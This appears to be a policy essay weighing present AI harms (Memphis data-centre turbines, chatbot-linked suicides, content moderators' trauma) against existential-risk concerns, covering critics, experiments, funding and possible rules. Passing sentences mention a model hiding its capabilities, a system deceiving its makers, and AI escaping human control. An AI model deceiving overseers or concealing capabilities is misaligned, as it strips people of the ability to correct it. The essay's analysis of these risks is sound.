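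Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of their historical claims, that companies aiming for a machine that can do anything end up with "unscoped" products, which nobody can test properly because nobody has settled what they are for. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, but a test of how well it did homework would not have revealed the danger his parents allege. But general-purpose products sell well, so companies might have built them even if nobody in the industry had heard of cosmism.

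The acronym also lumps opponents together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that it identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, but objects that Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. The label covers both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to halt advanced AI research worldwide, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. The treaty would probably close xAI's Colossus. Andreessen opposes any slowdown, and his policy would lead to more sites like Colossus.

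Torres has written that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the far future, but the family next to the turbines has to live with this decade's policies. Some of the people who most fear an AI takeover now also attack the successionists, as Dan Hendrycks did in his essay against utilitarianism.

### Who benefits?

In her more recent work, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) concentrates on the industry's interests. She says that longtermism presents AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project and so encourages people to play down the damage that AI companies do. She points out that Elon Musk called his own businesses "philanthropy". In 2022 he also posted a link to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the paper that counts the lives lost with each second of delay, and called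 it "likely the most important paper ever written".

Two years later, Musk's company was running gas turbines in Memphis without air permits. This sequence is about the closest anyone has come to connecting the philosophy with the pollution, but it doesn't show that one led to the other. The company was racing its rivals, so it already had a reason not to wait for the grid. In the second half of his paper, Bostrom also concludes that safety matters far more than speed, so anyone who used the paper to justify haste would have had to ignore that conclusion.

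Crary also examines longtermism's funding. The Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Donations that large can make an idea prominent whether or not it is good. But in 2023 the institute used its prominence to call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and an industry would not usually fund a campaign to slow its own work.

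James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that executives make themselves look indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they are responsible enough to prevent. They can then ask for huge investments and light regulation. When critics raise the environmental cost, he writes, the companies point to a future AGI that will solve climate change, much as Eric Schmidt did.

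O'Sullivan's account fits the promise of AGI better than it fits warnings of catastrophe. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can raise money on terms that an ordinary software firm could not. Fear of catastrophe has been less convenient for AI companies. In 2024 it led California's legislature to pass a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk supported the bill, however, and Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version. Large companies may also sometimes welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. But companies that found the fear useful would have had little reason to fight the main bill it produced.

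O'Sullivan's best example supports the same conclusion. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was about profit and never about saving humanity. If he is right, concern for humanity's future had little influence at OpenAI when it conflicted with profit, and is unlikely to be the main cause of the company's present harms.

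Crary and O'Sullivan also doubt the forecasts. Crary sees no reason to expect language models to become agents, meaning beings that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But companies already use these models to carry out long tasks unattended, and a system doing such tasks could be dangerous without meeting her definition. O'Sullivan notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century. Those failed predictions were a good reason for doubt when machines could do very little, but they are a much weaker reason now.

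Crary's main philosophical objection, which doesn't depend on forecasts, is that people who add up wellbeing from an abstract point of view can't see injustice, because they leave out the history that explains who gets hurt. A simple total counts a case of asthma in Boxtown the same as one anywhere else. It leaves out the residents' further complaint that yet another polluter has come to a Black neighbourhood already surrounded by heavy industry. Totals are still useful, because without one nobody would notice the people who will die in heatwaves thousands of miles away.

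### Becker and his reviewer

The science journalist Adam Becker attacked many of the same people in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that neither more technology nor more intelligence is likely to solve them. The quotation appears in a hostile review by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who co-edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom.

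Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He says Becker can't dismiss superintelligent AI as an impossible fantasy and also demand regulation to stop companies from building it. He also says Becker can't claim that people will never leave Earth and then complain that space settlement will drain resources from worthier causes.

Neither pair of claims is contradictory. Alchemists could waste a king's money and poison themselves with mercury even though they could not turn lead into gold. Likewise, an attempt to build a superintelligence could burn a great deal of gas even if it were bound to fail. Ćirković's objection works only against someone who fears the superintelligence itself and also calls it impossible.

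His other main objection is that Becker defines technology too narrowly. He quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world", and suggests that it includes social solutions. The turbine example supports Becker, though. Engineers worked out how to clean a turbine's exhaust decades ago, but no one made xAI install the equipment in Memphis in 2024.

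Ćirković has a better point about money. Becker writes of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", but a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, founded by a rich industrialist, supported his own book. If having a rich backer discredited an argument, it would discredit Becker's as well as Bostrom's.

The review also shows that the debate doesn't divide neatly into two sides. Ćirković defends research on existential risk but calls much of the alarm about AI "fashionable doomsterism", because he thinks new forms of life needn't wipe out the old ones. Yudkowsky would presumably disagree with that as much as with anything Becker writes.

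### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

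*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. According to this argument, such talk distracts because it brings hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

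Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk happens, whether that talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment in one year, to $25.2 billion, and probably explains much of the fear of existential risk as well. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have dominated policy by playing risks down. Politicians also kept working on current problems. Around the time Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he signed several on deepfakes, and one of his objections to the vetoed bill was that it overlooked smaller models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible.

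One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which by Crary's standards is a reason for suspicion. A more important problem with the reasoning is that continued attention to present harms doesn't rule out distraction, because those harms might otherwise have received even more. If press coverage of AI tripled while coverage of its present harms doubled, the harms would get more articles but a smaller share of the coverage.

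David Thorstad makes a subtler case about distraction. *Blog update*, a guide to his blog, lists it as the first of four harms of work on existential risk, alongside surveillance, delayed technology and inequality. Swoboda and colleagues summarise his essay as arguing that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, and that political leaders use it to divert attention from their failure to deal with present problems. Such an excuse could work even if voters cared as much as ever about harms from chatbots and cameras, because a minister who has opened an AI safety institute can say that the government is dealing with AI.

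### What frightening headlines do to people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone.

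Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter. Reading the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms rose slightly in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third. It should have dropped in both if people had a fixed amount of worry. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

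One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect again in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, and didn't find it.

This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such articles. People can also rate two problems highly without choosing between them, whereas legislators have to choose which bill to debate first, and a foundation can spend a dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals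 but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

### Money, research and law

The funding record doesn't look like concern for the far future is crowding out work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million for three years. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, it gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years, which is about 65% more per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, promised $500 million over five years for similar purposes.

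Nobody knows what those foundations would have given without the warnings, and alarm about AI in general may have helped both causes. But both causes have far less money than the industry. The $500 million and Buterin's $650 million add up to $1.15 billion, about what Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent and Meta together spent on capital projects in an average day of 2025. Even if campaigners against present harms received all the money given to work on existential risk, the industry would still far outspend them.

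O'Sullivan worries that young academics follow the money towards superintelligence research. That is plausible, but the available evidence is about who works with whom. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This separation makes it easy for researchers in each field to think the other is taking their students. Testing whether one field grows at the other's expense would require following researchers' careers and grants over time.

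The critics' case is strongest in government. At the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. O'Sullivan points out that Britain then built a public body around extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's attention, but the government gave national security and crime as its reasons, and the institute's new work included AI-made images of child abuse, so concern for the far future can't fully explain the change.

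O'Sullivan also complains that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reserved its firmest requirements for the most powerful future models. The order also addressed discrimination, fraud and job losses, but often by asking agencies to issue guidance. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, ending both kinds of protection. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state regulation of AI, which would likewise have blocked laws on chatbots and deepfakes as well as those on catastrophe. Child-safety campaigners and people worried about extinction both opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

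### The revolt against data centres

Present harms have readily drawn attention where voters can see them. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion worth in the next three months. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats by wide margins on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices, after campaigns about rising bills and data centres.

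In January 2026 Microsoft responded to the anger by promising to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, put back more water than it used, and stop asking towns for property tax cuts. In February, legislators in New York proposed a pause of at least three years on permits for new data centres, and several other states were considering pauses. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to construction until Congress had passed safeguards.

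All this happened while executives and philosophers were talking about superintelligence more than ever. If such talk strongly suppressed concern for present harms, it would be hard to explain why people in so many towns went to planning meetings. Sanders, a leader of the opposition, holds both worries and has warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control. People who fear an AI takeover may well vote for the same pause as people kept awake by the noise of cooling fans.

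But the revolt favours people who live near a site and can vote there. Much of it is about electricity bills, water, noise and house prices. A farmer who will face worse heat in 2060 can't attend a planning meeting in Georgia, and a blocked project may simply move to a county with less organised residents. The content moderators O'Sullivan describes, many of them in poor countries, have no say either. They look at violence and child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it, and suffer psychological trauma as a result. If their harm gets less attention, distance and poverty are at least as likely to be the reason as concern for the far future.

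### Rules that would help with both

Incident reporting is probably the easiest rule for both sides to support. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This could cover both a chatbot's part in a suicide and an AI's attack on a power grid. The main duty to report applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, but makers of the most powerful general models must report serious incidents too. If safeguards keep failing in long conversations, regulators can learn this from the reports before the same weakness appears in a system that controls something more dangerous.

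Whistleblower protection works in a similar way. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements discouraged them from reporting safety risks, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. An employee who knows that software has flagged hundreds of a boy's messages needs the same protection as one who has seen a model hide what it can do.

Outside audits could cover both kinds of risk if the auditors have enough access, but they find only what they test for. An expert in biological weapons may not know how a lonely 14-year-old talks to a chatbot. Requiring companies to publish the electricity use of each data centre would also help with both kinds of risk. Researchers could estimate emissions without guessing, and inspectors would have one more way to detect a large, undeclared training run.

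Liability is harder to stretch. Megan Garcia could sue over her son's death, and the prospect of more suits gives companies a reason to design safer products. But nobody can sue after an extinction, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way round this, which is to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company took such a risk. Suppose that an AI does $10 million of damage, and that its maker ran a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The extra damages would be

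$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $100 million.

The victims of the smaller accident would get a powerful claim, and the company would have to take the larger danger seriously. But a court would have to estimate the probability given here as one in 10,000, and experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of ten.

### Where the two compete

Many laws about catastrophic risk apply only to models trained with enormous computing power. Biden's order set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but a companion app can harm a teenager using a model well below that. A government that passed only such a law would leave most harms to users unaddressed. AlgorithmWatch objects to this kind of neglect in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need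 urgent governance.

Technical work on present harms can also differ from work on future risks. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but might do nothing to stop a powerful system from deceiving its makers. Publishing a model's inner workings lets outsiders study its flaws and reduces the control a few large companies have over AI, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the model back.

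The conflict is sharpest over privacy. To catch the rare user who wants help with a biological weapon, a company has to scan everyone's conversations and keep at least some of them. The same scanning might find a boy who is planning to kill himself. But it also produces records of people's worst moments, which hackers could steal or a later owner of the company could misuse. The company could delete most conversations within days and let only a small team see the rest, but investigators would then have less evidence when someone spreads his preparations over months.
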